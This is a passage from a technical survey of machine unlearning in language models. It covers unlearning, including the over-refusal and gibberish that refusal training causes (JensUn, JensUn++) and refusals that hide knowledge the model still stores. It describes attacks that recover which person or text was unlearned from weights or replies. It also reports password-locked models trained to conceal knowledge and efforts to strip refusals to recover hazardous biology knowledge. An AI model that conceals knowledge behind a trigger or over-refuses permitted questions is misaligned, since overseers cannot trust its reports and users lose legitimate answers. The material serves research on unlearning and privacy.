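The main experiments used retraining, and the method might reveal less when the model is trained to refuse instead. If the old and new versions still predict the same continuation of "Evelyn Desmet was born in", comparing those predictions adds nothing, although the attacker could then look for the answer in either version.

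### Gradients from the model's weights

An attacker who has a model's weights may not need an earlier copy of the model. *FUMA* (Forensic Unlearning Membership Attacks), by Mou, Deepak and colleagues, shows that the weights alone can reveal which question a developer unlearned. The paper was published as *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*.

In the test, the developer unlearns a single question-answer pair. The attacker receives the altered model and a list of questions without their answers. Exactly one of the questions is the unlearned one, and the attacker has to rank them all by how likely each is to be that question. The other questions can be about anything in the dataset in the easier version, but are about the same person in the harder one. The questions come from TOFU and from RWKU, a set of questions about 200 real public figures.

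Mou and colleagues built 258 unlearned models, varying the data, the number of unlearned questions and the length of training. Their main comparison covers 101 models with five candidate questions each. The table shows how often each attack ranked the right question first in the easier version.

| Attack | Access | Right question first |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | 0.200 |
| GPT-4 reads the replies | text | 0.225 |
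| Loss over several sampled answers | probabilities | 0.227 |
| Size of the gradient | weights | 0.405 |
| Adapter gradient divided by other gradients | weights | 0.990 |

The last attack was just as accurate in the harder version, while the plain gradient attack's accuracy fell to 0.346 and the loss attack's to 0.207. With 1,000 candidates instead of five, the last attack still ranked the right question first 98% of the time, and the loss attack never did.

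The adapter in the table comes from LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. The developer leaves the original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains a small addition to it:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains nearly 17 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so the developer trains only 65,536 numbers. $B$ and $A$ together form the adapter, which contains every change the unlearning makes.

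The gradient measures how much the loss on a question would respond to a small change in each weight. Mou and colleagues suggest that it works better than the loss because unlearning creates a narrow bump, raising the loss on one question while leaving similar questions almost unchanged. As a simplified example, suppose unlearning moves a single adapter weight $a$ from 0 to 1, the loss on the forgotten question is $0.5+2a$, and the loss on an unrelated, difficult question is always 3. After unlearning, the losses are 2.5 and 3, so an attacker who looks for the highest loss picks the wrong question. The slopes are 2 and 0, so looking for the largest slope would identify the forgotten question.

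Some questions produce large gradients throughout the network simply because they are difficult for the model. Dividing the average gradient in the adapter by the average elsewhere corrects for this. The adapter gradients alone identified the right question 79% of the time, and the ratio identified it 99% of the time.

Two other results support the explanation. When Mou and colleagues subtracted the original model's loss from the unlearned model's, the loss attack's success rate rose from 0.198 to 0.493. The change in loss is therefore far more informative than the loss itself, but measuring it requires an earlier copy of the model. They also measured how sharply the loss surface curves around each question. The target questions had the same average curvature as the others before unlearning, but 0.24 standard deviations more afterwards.

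The near-perfect result requires the attacker to tell the adapter from the rest of the weights. A developer can add $BA$ into $W$ before publishing a model, and ordinary fine-tuning has no adapter. Gradients outside the adapter identified the right question only 33% of the time. Mou and colleagues found that the adapter's rank made little difference, and they expect the attack to work after full fine-tuning too, but they didn't test this.

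The results also do not measure refusal training directly. The abstracts of both versions mention four unlearning methods, one of which trains the model to give answers such as "No idea". But according to the earlier version, Mou and colleagues used gradient difference for all the experiments, after finding that it performed best of the four. Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set by gradient ascent while training the model to keep its answers on the retain set.

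A model trained to refuse might also show a steep local change in loss, since a small step back in the weights could restore the old answer. But this depends on the loss on the old answer rising, and simple refusal training may hardly change that loss. An attacker could measure the gradient of the loss on "I don't know" to detect the refusal itself, which FUMA doesn't do.

### Why the FUMA text attack did so badly

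When Mou and colleagues ran the text attack on 71 models, GPT-4 picked the unlearned question for 16 of them (0.225), only slightly more than the 14 or so expected from guessing. That seems hard to reconcile with the results of Au and colleagues, who identified single targets from text without error, or of Tiwary and colleagues, who reached an AUC of 0.88 for single replies. The experiments differ in three ways that together can explain the gap.

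The first is the unlearning method. Gradient difference doesn't train the model to refuse, so the altered model tends to give another answer of the usual form. Mou and colleagues print one model's replies, at intervals during the unlearning, to the question of where Evelyn Desmet was born. After 700 passes over the question, the model said that she was born in "the beautiful city of Montreal". After 600 passes, the number used in the main experiments, it still said Brussels, so the text attack had nothing unusual to find in that reply. If the model had said "I don't know" while answering the other four questions normally, GPT-4 would probably have noticed.

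The size of the forget set also matters. Most FUMA models unlearned one question, so there is at most one strange reply to find. Au and colleagues' models unlearned several questions about the same subject, so their search could add up evidence from many replies.

Finally, the tasks are different. GPT-4 had to choose among five questions after seeing one reply to each. Mou and colleagues used only the TOFU models for this test, because GPT-4 might have known the right answers about real people. GPT-4 therefore couldn't recognise a wrong but plausible answer about a fictitious author. Targeted Active Search doesn't need to know the answers, because it compares the replies about one person with those about everyone else. The FUMA result shows that fluent wrong answers are hard to detect by reading them once, but it doesn't show that refusals are also hard to detect.

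### Reconstructing a text from the change in weights

The most demanding attack in this group requires the weights from both before and after the unlearning. It is another part of Du and colleagues' leakage attack, and it tries to reconstruct the removed text without any candidates. Unlearning a text moves the weights in a direction that depends on that text. The attacker therefore searches for a text $\hat{x}$ whose own unlearning step $g(\hat{x})$ would point in the same direction as the observed change $\Delta\theta$, by minimising

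$$1-\frac{g(\hat{x})\cdot\Delta\theta}{\|g(\hat{x})\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|}.$$

This measure is 0 when the two directions match exactly and 1 when they are at right angles. Trying every possible text would take too long, so the attacker gradually adjusts the numerical form of the words, then converts the result back into words.

The reconstructions contained 66% to 82% of the original words for one of the two models, depending on the dataset and unlearning method, and 15% to 47% for the other, where the recovered words were often out of order. The models had trained on 1,000 texts and then unlearned one of them. Unlearning more texts at once would mix their effects in one change.

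The attacker must also know the unlearning method, which Du and colleagues think a business partner of the developer might. They did not test the attack on refusal training, where the change in weights would depend on both the question and the refusal. If the refusal were a stock phrase that the attacker could guess, the attacker would have less to work out.

### Detecting that a model has undergone unlearning

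FUMA and Targeted Active Search both assume that the developer has unlearned something, which an attacker could check first. In work presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, Yiwei Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell unlearned models from their originals by their outputs, with over 90% accuracy. Their main experiments used NPO and a method that disrupts the model's internal activations, so they too provide little evidence about refusal training.

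An attacker can learn from this kind of test that the developer removed something, but not what or whom. The test could still prevent some of the false accusations that Targeted Active Search would produce on an ordinary model. Someone auditing a developer's claims could use the same test.

### Risk to the people who were not forgotten

Removing Jane Roe's records may also expose other patients. Hayes and colleagues measured this on image classifiers by running U-LiRA on the retained items before and after unlearning. The attack became more successful for nearly 70% of the retained items when the unlearning method combined gradient ascent on the forget set with further training on the retain set. They think this further training is probably the cause, because training again on the same items makes a model more likely to memorise them.

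An earlier copy of the model could make this worse. The retain loss keeps the model's predictions on retained data steady, but its predictions on data it never saw can drift. An attacker with both versions could therefore take an unusually small change as a sign that a record is in the retain set, and a large one as a sign that it was removed.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends membership inference to data outside the forget set, and reports that its attack remains effective on language models. That test used Pythia-70m, which has only 70 million weights, on a text classification task. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent and NPO, each with a retain loss added. The test did not include refusal training.

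The concern may still apply to refusal training, because most versions of it also use a retain loss. A hospital that wants its assistant to keep answering questions about other patients would train it on those patients' records again each time somebody asked to be removed. Hayes and colleagues suggest doing this training with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the weights.

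## Why template refusals can unbalance training and reduce utility

Refusal training should change only a model's replies about Evelyn Desmet, but it often changes more. The forget loss can change the weights so much that the model gets worse at unrelated tasks before the retain loss can correct it, a problem called unbalanced optimisation. The model may also refuse questions it should still answer, such as where Ingrid Christensen was born, which is called over-refusal. It may also produce degenerate text, such as "NoNoNoNo", instead of an answer or a proper refusal.

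These failures often appear together but can occur separately. Peleg and colleagues used JensUn, which trains a model towards a repeated "No idea", to remove four topics in turn from Qwen3.5-9B. Afterwards, 92% of the model's replies to forget-set questions were gibberish, but it still correctly answered 38.7% of questions about the most closely related retained facts, compared with 40.0% before. A model can also lose its utility without producing degenerate text, for example by answering every question with a well-written "I don't know".

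### How the balance shifts during training

As the Desmet example showed, ordinary cross-entropy raises the score of the first refusal token, "I", in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. This factor falls from 0.999 when $p$ is 0.001 to 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99.

Some retain losses, such as the one in JensUn, compare the model with a frozen copy of the original. The two models are identical at the first step, so the retain loss and its gradient are both zero. The retain loss counteracts forgetting only after the forget loss has changed the weights. The forget loss therefore dominates early in training, and as its influence fades, the retain loss can then repair some of the damage. A retain loss that trains on correct answers also starts small if the model already gives those answers with high probability.

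Singh and colleagues chose the Jensen-Shannon divergence because it pulls more gently at the start. Their derivation gives the pull on the target token as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p\,(1-p)\,\log\frac{1+p}{p}.$$

| Probability of the refusal token | Pull under cross-entropy | Pull under Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.023 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.108 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.137 |
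| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

A developer can make up for smaller gradients with a higher learning rate, so how the gradients change during training matters more than their size. The cross-entropy gradient is largest at the start, before the retain loss counteracts it. The Jensen-Shannon gradient peaks when the refusal token has a probability of about 0.3, and by then the retain loss has begun to take effect.

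The argument has two weaknesses. Singh and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so a small gradient does not always mean a small step. Also, at the first step only the forget loss produces a gradient, whichever divergence the developer picks.

Using the same refusal for every question makes the early push more uniform. Suppose a batch contains 16 forget-set questions whose old answers begin with 16 different words. On average, training pushes "I" up by 0.999 and each old opening word down by only about 0.06. The model uses the same weights for every question, so one easy way to reduce the loss is to make "I" more likely to start any reply, including replies about people outside the forget set.

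Some developers vary the refusal for this reason. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) draws each refusal from a pool of 100 wordings so that the model does not overfit to one of them. This probably helps only partly. If the pool had ten equally common opening words, the average pull on each would start near 0.1, but the ten pulls together would still add up to about 1. Many ways of saying "I don't know" also begin with the same word.

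### What happens to utility

Singh and colleagues compared two losses by training two versions of Llama-3.2-3B to give the same response, "No idea". One used the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the other the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is equivalent to cross-entropy when the target is a single token. They tuned the training settings separately for each version. The forget set contained 100 facts about five historical topics, including the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars, which were fishing disputes between Iceland and Britain.

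| Model | Forgotten facts still recoverable | Retained questions answered correctly | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.0% | 60.1% | 0.50 |
| Kullback-Leibler | 1.0% | 51.3% | 0.36 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.0% | 56.0% | 0.48 |

A fact counts as recoverable if the model gives the answer to any of several rewordings of the question. The win rate comes from a judge model that compares each model's replies to 300 general instructions with the original model's, so 0.5 means equal quality. The two versions forgot roughly equally well, but the Kullback-Leibler version lost much more of its general ability. Both used the same refusal, so its wording can't explain the difference. But their retain losses also differed, so the experiment doesn't show that the forget loss alone was responsible.

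The win rate of the Kullback-Leibler version fell sharply at the start of training, when its forget gradients were large and its retain gradients were small. It never recovered, and doubling the training from 200 to 400 steps raised the final win rate only from 0.36 to 0.38. In the Jensen-Shannon version, the two gradients stayed close in size and the win rate stayed roughly level.

A refusal template may affect replies to requests unrelated to the forget set. When asked for a snarky one-sentence summary of the film *The Shining*, the Kullback-Leibler version began, "No, not that The Shining, the other one." "No" is also the first word of the template "No idea". This is only one example, and the rest of the reply was a fair summary of the film.

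The damage did not show up on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where the Kullback-Leibler version scored 58.1 and the Jensen-Shannon version scored 57.7. MMLU only requires the model to rank the given options, so a model can do well on it and still write poor replies.

JensUn also hurts performance on retained questions early in training. The model's accuracy on the forget set reached zero within 100 steps, but its performance on retained questions dropped over the first 50 steps and took until about step 175 to recover. If a developer had stopped training as soon as forget-set accuracy reached zero, some of that damage would have remained.

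This imbalance differs from the collapse that gradient ascent causes. The refusal loss cannot go below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the model learns to refuse, so most of the risk comes early in training.

Refusal training had already performed poorly in Maini and colleagues' tests on TOFU, before JensUn. When Singh and colleagues ran plain refusal training with default settings on RWKU, the benchmark about real public figures, it looked harmless only because it had barely changed the model. The win rate was 0.48 and retained knowledge hardly changed, but ordinary questions could still recover 74.8% of the facts the model was meant to forget, compared with 78.6% before training.

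Singh and colleagues' tables give one figure for each method, with no spread across repeated runs. The gap between 0.36 and 0.48 is probably too large to be due to chance, but differences of a point or two in other papers may not be meaningful.

### When a name or a question form triggers the refusal

Over-refusal can occur even if the two losses are well balanced. Suppose the forget set contains twenty private questions about Evelyn Desmet, all with the target "I don't know". The developer wants the model to refuse only questions about these facts, but a simpler rule, refusing whenever "Evelyn Desmet" appears, fits the training data just as well. A model that learned this rule would also refuse to name her published novels. If the forget set instead asked where many different authors were born, the model could learn to refuse any question about an author's birthplace, including Christensen's.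 Only retained questions that the simpler rule would wrongly refuse train the model to follow the intended rule instead.

In preliminary experiments, Gu and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to say "I don't know" tends to link the phrase to surface patterns in the question. They were mainly concerned that the model stops refusing when a user rewords the question. Linking the phrase to surface patterns can also cause over-refusal, where the model refuses harmless questions that contain the same patterns.

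Peleg and colleagues tested for such triggers after removing the Challenger disaster from Llama-3.2-3B. They asked ten questions that used the word "Challenger" with another meaning, such as the Dodge car or the deepest part of the ocean. For this test, they had trained the models on a simple dataset whose retained questions didn't contain "Challenger". Six of the ten replies from the model trained with JensUn contained "No". When asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger", it replied, "No letter appears twice in the word." When the question spelled the word with a small c, the model correctly answered "L".

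This problem can also occur without a refusal target. RMU disrupts the model's internal activations and doesn't train a refusal, yet it produced gibberish for all ten questions with the capital letter and plausible answers to the lower-case versions. JensUn++ does train a refusal, but it didn't refuse any of the ten questions.

JensUn++ failed a harder test, though. After training on the same simple dataset, it refused to say what year the shuttle Challenger first flew. Accuracy on such questions about the shuttle fell from 44% in the original model to zero. Several methods without a refusal target also scored zero.

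With broader training data, over-refusal can be much rarer. Singh and colleagues asked their JensUn model 400 retained questions on subjects close to the forgotten topics, each in ten wordings. Of the 4,000 replies, 3.4% were refusals and another 0.8% were degenerate repetitions of refusal words. None contained the exact template phrase "No idea", so a search for it would have missed all of them.

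The rate varied widely by topic, from 0.5% for questions about other space missions to 2.8% for those related to Salem and 9.0% for those related to the Cod Wars. For about 47 of the 400 questions, the model refused or gave a degenerate reply to at least one wording. The model had trained on these 400 questions, though not in all the same wordings, so it might do worse on questions it had never seen.

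The usual retain loss may not be enough to prevent over-refusal, so Yuan and colleagues added an answer preservation loss, and Zhang and colleagues added boundary questions to RULE.

Models that handle images have a similar problem. *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* (2026) describes a system that adds a refusal component to a model and trains that component on one group of forgotten concepts after another. Because the component trains only on examples that call for a refusal, it also reacts to retained images that partly resemble a forgotten concept. The system therefore multiplies the component's effect by a relevance score between 0 and 1. An image unrelated to anything forgotten scores near 0, which almost switches the component off. This limits over-refusal without further training, but it relies on the score to distinguish a forgotten concept from a similar one.

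### How JensUn++ tries to prevent the damage

JensUn++ keeps the Jensen-Shannon divergence but adjusts the strength of the forget loss throughout training. Peleg and colleagues found that even with this divergence, the forget gradient dominates at first and the retain gradient dominates later. At each step they measure the size of both gradients at the model's output scores, $\|g_f\|$ for forgetting and $\|g_r\|$ for retaining, and compute

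$$\alpha=\frac{\|g_r\|}{\|g_f\|+\epsilon},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\lambda_f\,\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_f+\lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_r,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose that early in training the forget gradient has size 0.2 and the retain gradient 0.02. Then $\alpha$ is 0.1, which shrinks the forget gradient to 0.02. If the forget gradient later falls to 0.002 while the retain gradient stays at 0.02, $\alpha$ becomes 10 and raises the forget gradient to 0.02. With the settings for Llama, $\lambda_f=0.33$ and $\lambda_r=1$, the weighted forget gradient is always about a third the size of the weighted retain gradient when this scaling is applied. Peleg and colleagues apply it only when both losses are above a small threshold, so it has no effect on the first step, when the retain loss is zero.

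The first token gets half of the total weight, so in a ten-token refusal it counts nine times as much as each of the others. The retain loss uses the same weights and therefore puts the most emphasis on the first word of the correct answer, where an unwanted refusal would begin. Peleg and colleagues did not test this weighting separately.

To discourage shortcuts, they pair each retained question with a forget-set question of similar form. In one pair, the forget-set question is how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart, and the retained question is how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. A model that refused every question beginning "How many seconds after" would get the retained question wrong. During training on retained questions, they also sometimes put a forget-set question and its refusal before the retained one, so the model must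 answer normally straight after an example of a refusal.

When pairing was removed from five methods, the share of retained questions answered correctly fell by 2.2 percentage points for JensUn and 2.5 for JensUn++, but rose by 1.0 to 3.1 points for the three methods that only suppress the old answer. This fits the idea that a shared refusal makes a model more likely to learn shortcuts, but the differences are small and come from single runs on one topic.

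Loss balancing had little effect on utility. Without it, the model did not forget the facts at the usual learning rate. At a learning rate about 13 times higher, it forgot them all, answered 49.8% of retained questions correctly, compared with 50.5% with balancing, and produced gibberish in 0.1% of its replies to forget-set questions. Balancing therefore can't be the main reason JensUn++ avoids degenerate text.

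### Removing one topic after another

A company that receives erasure requests over several years will have to unlearn data repeatedly, and the damage to the model can build up. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens. Each removal reduces utility a little. Early removals can also make the model partly forget data that it is due to unlearn later. If the developer then applies the full training to that data, it changes the model more than necessary.

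They tested this by using an NPO-based method to remove five groups of TOFU data from a model. Removing the groups in sequence reduced utility more than removing each one separately from the original model, even though the amount of forgetting was similar. Refusal training may suffer less from the second problem. If earlier removals have already made the model likely to refuse a question, training it to refuse changes it only a little. But the model would then have been refusing the question before anyone asked for the data to be removed.

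Peleg and colleagues ran a similar test with refusals. They removed the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship, either one at a time in that order or all at once. The table shows the share of questions about the closest retained facts that each model answered correctly. These facts, such as the outfit Spears wore in a music video, concern the same people and things as the forgotten topics.

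| Model | Before unlearning | JensUn, in sequence | JensUn++, in sequence | JensUn, all at once | JensUn++, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0% | 25.3% | 38.7% | 37.3% | 36.0% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 38.7% | 24.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.0% | 38.7% | 37.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

JensUn++ did much better than JensUn on Llama, and somewhat better on Ministral, when the developers removed the topics one at a time. It had no advantage on Qwen or when they removed all the topics at once. The scores are consistent with 75 questions per model, so the largest gap, between 38.7% and 25.3%, would be ten questions.

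The difference in degenerate text was far larger and more consistent. On Llama, after the four removals, 77% of JensUn's replies were gibberish, while none of JensUn++'s were. Across all three models and both orders of removal, the rate was between 73% and 92% for JensUn and never above 0.1% for JensUn++. A judge model classified the replies, and it disagreed with human raters on only 4 of 278.

JensUn++ still reduces utility. After the four removals, Llama scored 48.5 for the quality of its general replies, where 50 means as good as the original model. Qwen scored only 36.2, though this was better than its 27.3 with JensUn. Even after training on the more detailed dataset, Llama refused to say what material covered the shuttle's nose cap, a question unrelated to the disaster.

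### How much of the harm comes from the template

The loss and the training data seem to matter more than the wording of the refusal. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, changing the loss while keeping the refusal "No idea" raised the win rate from 0.36 to 0.48. Keeping the Jensen-Shannon loss and changing the refusal to "Don't know that" gave a win rate of 0.44, and the model still forgot everything.

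The choice of data made an even larger difference. The original model answered 44% of the closest questions about the Challenger shuttle. After unlearning with JensUn++, it answered none when trained on the simple dataset, but 36% when trained on one that included other questions about the shuttle. Both runs used the same refusal, although their learning rates differed slightly.

Peleg and colleagues also varied the opening word of their refusal while keeping the loss and the data fixed. The model answered 50.5% of retained questions correctly with "Unfortunately,", 48.8% with "Sorry,", 47.5% with "Actually," and 49.2% with no added word. Differences this small could be due to chance.

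Leaving out the refusal does not reliably protect utility either. After the four removals from Llama, the model trained with NPO, which has no refusal target, answered 43.3% of all retained questions correctly, compared with 50.0% for JensUn and 51.6% for JensUn++. Another method without a refusal target did about as well as JensUn++, at 51.8%.

None of these tests isolates the effect of using a template, because they compare one fixed refusal with another or with methods that differ in many other ways. To measure that effect, researchers would have to compare a single refusal with a varied set and with refusals written for each question, while keeping the loss and the data the same. For now, the shortcut is a plausible explanation for part of the over-refusal, and the pairing experiment modestly supports it.

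The template probably explains most of JensUn's degenerate text, because the target has no natural stopping point. The answers in Peleg and colleagues' tests were one to four words long, so a target could be as short as "No". JensUn++ always trains on a complete refusal. Removing its loss balancing, its pairing or its training on partial answers hardly changed the amount of gibberish, so the complete refusal is the most likely reason JensUn++ produces less of it.

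### Narrow refusals and broad refusals

Better training data reduces over-refusal by teaching the model exactly which questions to refuse, but it also makes the forgotten subject easier to find. Targeted Active Search uses the same comparisons as Peleg and colleagues' training pairs and Zhang and colleagues' questions with swapped names. An attacker gets the clearest result when the model refuses only questions about the forgotten subject, such as Evelyn Desmet.

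A rough calculation shows how much utility a developer would have to give up to hide who was forgotten. Suppose, as in the earlier example with 223 authors, that the model refuses 95% of questions about the forgotten person. If it also refuses 4.2% of comparable questions about others, which was JensUn's overall rate of refusals and degenerate replies, each refusal raises the odds that a person was forgotten by a factor of about 23. At the 9.0% rate near the Cod Wars, the factor is about 11. To keep it down to 2, the model would have to refuse nearly half of comparable questions about people nobody asked to remove.

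Accidental over-refusal is a poor way to get that protection because it tends to cluster around the forgotten subject. In Au and colleagues' experiments, stray refusals about neighbouring contracts did not protect the target companies. Refusals hide a person better if they cover a whole category evenly. But if the hospital's assistant protected Jane Roe by refusing to discuss any patient's medication, doctors could no longer use it to look up what their other patients are taking.

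## What the model still knows behind the refusal

A model can refuse a question and still store the answer, because simple refusal training changes how the reply begins but leaves the old answer mostly intact. Once the model refuses reliably, the training loss is low, so further training does little to change the stored fact.

Some researchers exploit this to make models hide knowledge on purpose. *Seamless Deception* (2026) explains that they train a model to refuse questions such as "Who is Einstein?" but add the same questions to the retain set with a secret password in front. The model then answers anyone who gives the password. This shows that a model can learn to refuse questions and still keep the knowledge, although ordinary refusal training doesn't reward it for keeping the knowledge as this method does.

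Target leakage is more serious when the model still has the hidden knowledge, because a conspicuous refusal shows an outsider where to look for it. Suppose it takes 50 reworded questions (an invented figure) to get a hidden answer out of a model. If the outsider couldn't tell the forgotten author from the other 222, they might have to ask 50 questions about each, or 11,150 in all. If refusals identify the author after three questions about each candidate, the total falls to 719, with 669 questions to find the author and 50 to get the answer.

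### Recognising an answer without giving it

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, trained two copies of Qwen3-8B to refuse geography questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. Both copies refused all 159 test questions. Yet when asked to rate a list of candidate answers that included the true one, the copies rated the true answer highest 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model, so the refusals must have been hiding knowledge.

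An outsider would have gained nothing from these particular models, because the much smaller model that proposed the candidates was already slightly more accurate. Its most common answer was right for 85.2% of the facts, compared with 83.7% using the refusing models' ratings. But capital cities are common knowledge, and no other model is likely to supply Jane Roe's prescription. There are also few enough HIV medicines to list, so an outsider could ask the assistant to rate each one, and the ratings could expose her even if the assistant never produced the name itself.

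### Refusals that do not last

Gu and colleagues looked for the same gap in nine unlearning methods. They used the biology questions from WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, and did most of the work on a model called Zephyr-7B. Only one of the nine, IDK+AP, trains the model to refuse. They measured three things:

- **Accuracy** on multiple-choice questions with four options. The test takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability, so refusing can't lower the score. Guessing gives 25%.
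- **Rejection rate**, the share of questions without options that the model declines or says it can't answer.
- **Consistency**, the share of those refusals that survive when the researchers ask whether the model is really sure it doesn't know.

If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $a=k+(1-k)/4$, so

$$k=\frac{a-0.25}{0.75}.$$

A model that had lost the material would have accuracy near 25% and $k$ near zero. Gu and colleagues give full figures for IDK+AP on a second model, which they call Llama-3-8B in one place and Qwen3-8B in another. The last row of the table below is the product of the two rows above it.

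| | Original model | After IDK+AP |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 71.1% | 70.7% |
| Rejection rate | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Refusals that survived a second asking | 94.1% | 35.5% |
| Questions refused both times | 5.6% | 5.3% |

According to the formula, the model contained about 61% of the answers both before and after. Gu and colleagues call this knowledge masked because it stayed about the same while refusals more than doubled.

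These figures alone don't prove that the model knew the answers it refused to give. It got 29% of the multiple-choice questions wrong, and in principle all its refusals could have been on those questions. Correct answers and refusals are certain to overlap only when accuracy and the rejection rate add up to more than 100%, as they did for Proud and Fram's models on the questions with a listed answer. On Zephyr, IDK+AP combined high accuracy with a high rejection rate, but Gu and colleagues report those results only in a plot.

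The last row suggests that the extra refusals were fragile, since the number of questions the model refused both times was no higher than before training. However, the follow-up asked only whether the model was sure, not for the answer, and "No" is an ambiguous reply to a question about not knowing. Also, in the refusals that Gu and colleagues describe using for IDK+AP, the model declines to discuss biological weapons instead of saying it doesn't know. A model trained on them might correctly say that it isn't sure it doesn't know. The unchanged accuracy is stronger evidence of masking than the low consistency.

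The other methods failed differently. RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activations, preserved general knowledge, but the model refused only 1.4% of the biology questions and often made up an answer. NPO lowered the second model's accuracy to 28%. When Gu and colleagues added "I don't know" as a fifth option, that model chose it 71% of the time. It chose the fifth option just as often when they changed the words to "I like the weather in California," so its choice of "I don't know" can't be taken as an admission of ignorance.

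### ReVa: forget first, then refuse

Gu and colleagues propose a remedy called ReVa, short for refusal-vector alignment. It starts from a model that has already undergone unlearning with RMU. The researchers ask this model 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a certain John Smith has in his brain, and instruct it to admit when it doesn't know. They record its activations just before each reply and average them to get a vector $\mathbf{r}$. Training then moves the activations for forget-set texts towards that vector:

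$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReVa}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L(x)}\sum_{t\in x}\big\|\mathbf{a}_\theta(t;x)-c\,\mathbf{r}\big\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_\theta(t;x)$ is the activation for token $t$ at a chosen layer, $L(x)$ is the number of tokens in the text and $c$ sets the scale. A heavily weighted retain loss limits changes to other activations. Unlike LUNAR, which preserves the differences between questions, ReVa pushes the activation of every forget-set token toward a single point.

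The table gives results for Zephyr. BLUR is a variant of RMU.

| Model | Refused at first | Refused both times |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then IDK+AP | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

Applying RMU and ReVa lowered multiple-choice accuracy from 64.7% to 30.6%, and the model still followed instructions 94.6% of the time. IDK+AP alone lowered the instruction-following rate from 99.0% to 26.6% on Zephyr but left it at 100% on the second model. Training took about 6 minutes with ReVa and 211 minutes with IDK+AP.

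The model's rejection rate still fell from 64% to 25% over five rounds of reworded questions. The model also chose an "I don't know" option in fewer than 8% of multiple-choice questions, even though its accuracy suggests it was mostly guessing.

ReVa depends on the earlier unlearning. When Gu and colleagues skipped RMU, the best version of ReVa left accuracy at 64.7%, and the model refused only 2.4% of questions. So if RMU has only hidden the knowledge, ReVa teaches the model to say it doesn't know facts it still stores. One experiment suggests that RMU can leave knowledge in place. Peleg and colleagues used it to remove the Challenger disaster from a small Llama model, training only on direct questions. Direct questions then recovered 4% of the facts, but reversed questions, which state the fact and ask what it refers to, recovered all of them.

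### Training forgetting and refusal together

The method that Chen and colleagues designed for models that handle images, called FASD, trains forgetting and refusal at the same time. They tested it on invented people with photographs and biographies. To see past the refusals, they required the model to name one of four options. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 120 questions about forgotten people:

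| Model | Accuracy when forced to choose |
|---|---|
| Original | 64.2% |
| Original, instructed to say "I don't know" | 43.3% |
| FASD without the forgetting part | 50.0% |
| FASD without the refusal part | 58.3% |
| Full FASD | 15.8% |

The instructed model refused every question when it was free to, but scored much better than chance when it had to choose an answer. Its score was still 21 points lower than the original model's, even though the instruction changed no weights and so removed no knowledge. A lower forced-choice score therefore doesn't prove that knowledge is gone, because a tendency to refuse can also lower it.

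In the ablations, the forgetting part hardly reduced accuracy without the refusal part, but the two together brought it below chance. This doesn't fit neatly with the idea that the two parts serve separate functions, and it isn't clear why they depend on each other so much.

A score below chance can leak information, because if a model picks the right answer less often than chance, ruling out its first choice improves the odds of guessing correctly. Chen and colleagues checked for this and found that discarding the model's first choice and guessing among the other three would be right 28.1% of the time. Rotating the order of the options gave an accuracy of 27.7%. Both figures are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

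The forgetting didn't carry over well to altered photographs. On a test set that combined altered photographs with reworded questions, the same model scored 40.0%, down from 60.8% before unlearning. It scored 3.9% when only the questions were reworded, so the altered photographs probably caused the higher score. The model may have lost the link between one picture and a person's details but kept some of the details.

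### When the refusals stop

If a refusal only hides knowledge the model still has, removing the model's tendency to refuse should bring the answers back. One researcher tried this in 2026 on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B and could remove refusals cleanly in only one. That model stopped refusing harmful requests, but its score on hazardous biology questions didn't rise. Its developers had used a variant of RMU, so the result is weak evidence about models trained to refuse. The test was also uninformative for the version trained with IDK+AP, because that model already complied with most harmful requests.

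Other interventions raised the biology scores of several of the six models, which suggests that some knowledge had survived but was not hidden behind a general refusal mechanism. But the higher scores overstated the recovery, since in a sample from the RMU models, fewer than half of the newly correct answers came with reasoning that supported them.

Gu and colleagues' model lost almost none of its accuracy on the biology questions, but the IDK+AP version lost about half, though its general knowledge seems to have suffered as well. Two models trained by the same named method can evidently differ a great deal in how much they still know.

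### What harder questions can establish

JensUn++ is the best evidence that a model can be trained to refuse a question without revealing the answer in its replies to related ones. Peleg and colleagues tested it on 100 facts across their four topics. One direct question was how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. The reversed version was which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and an indirect version referred only to the disaster of January 1986. Each question had 15 variants, and a fact counted as known if any reply revealed it.

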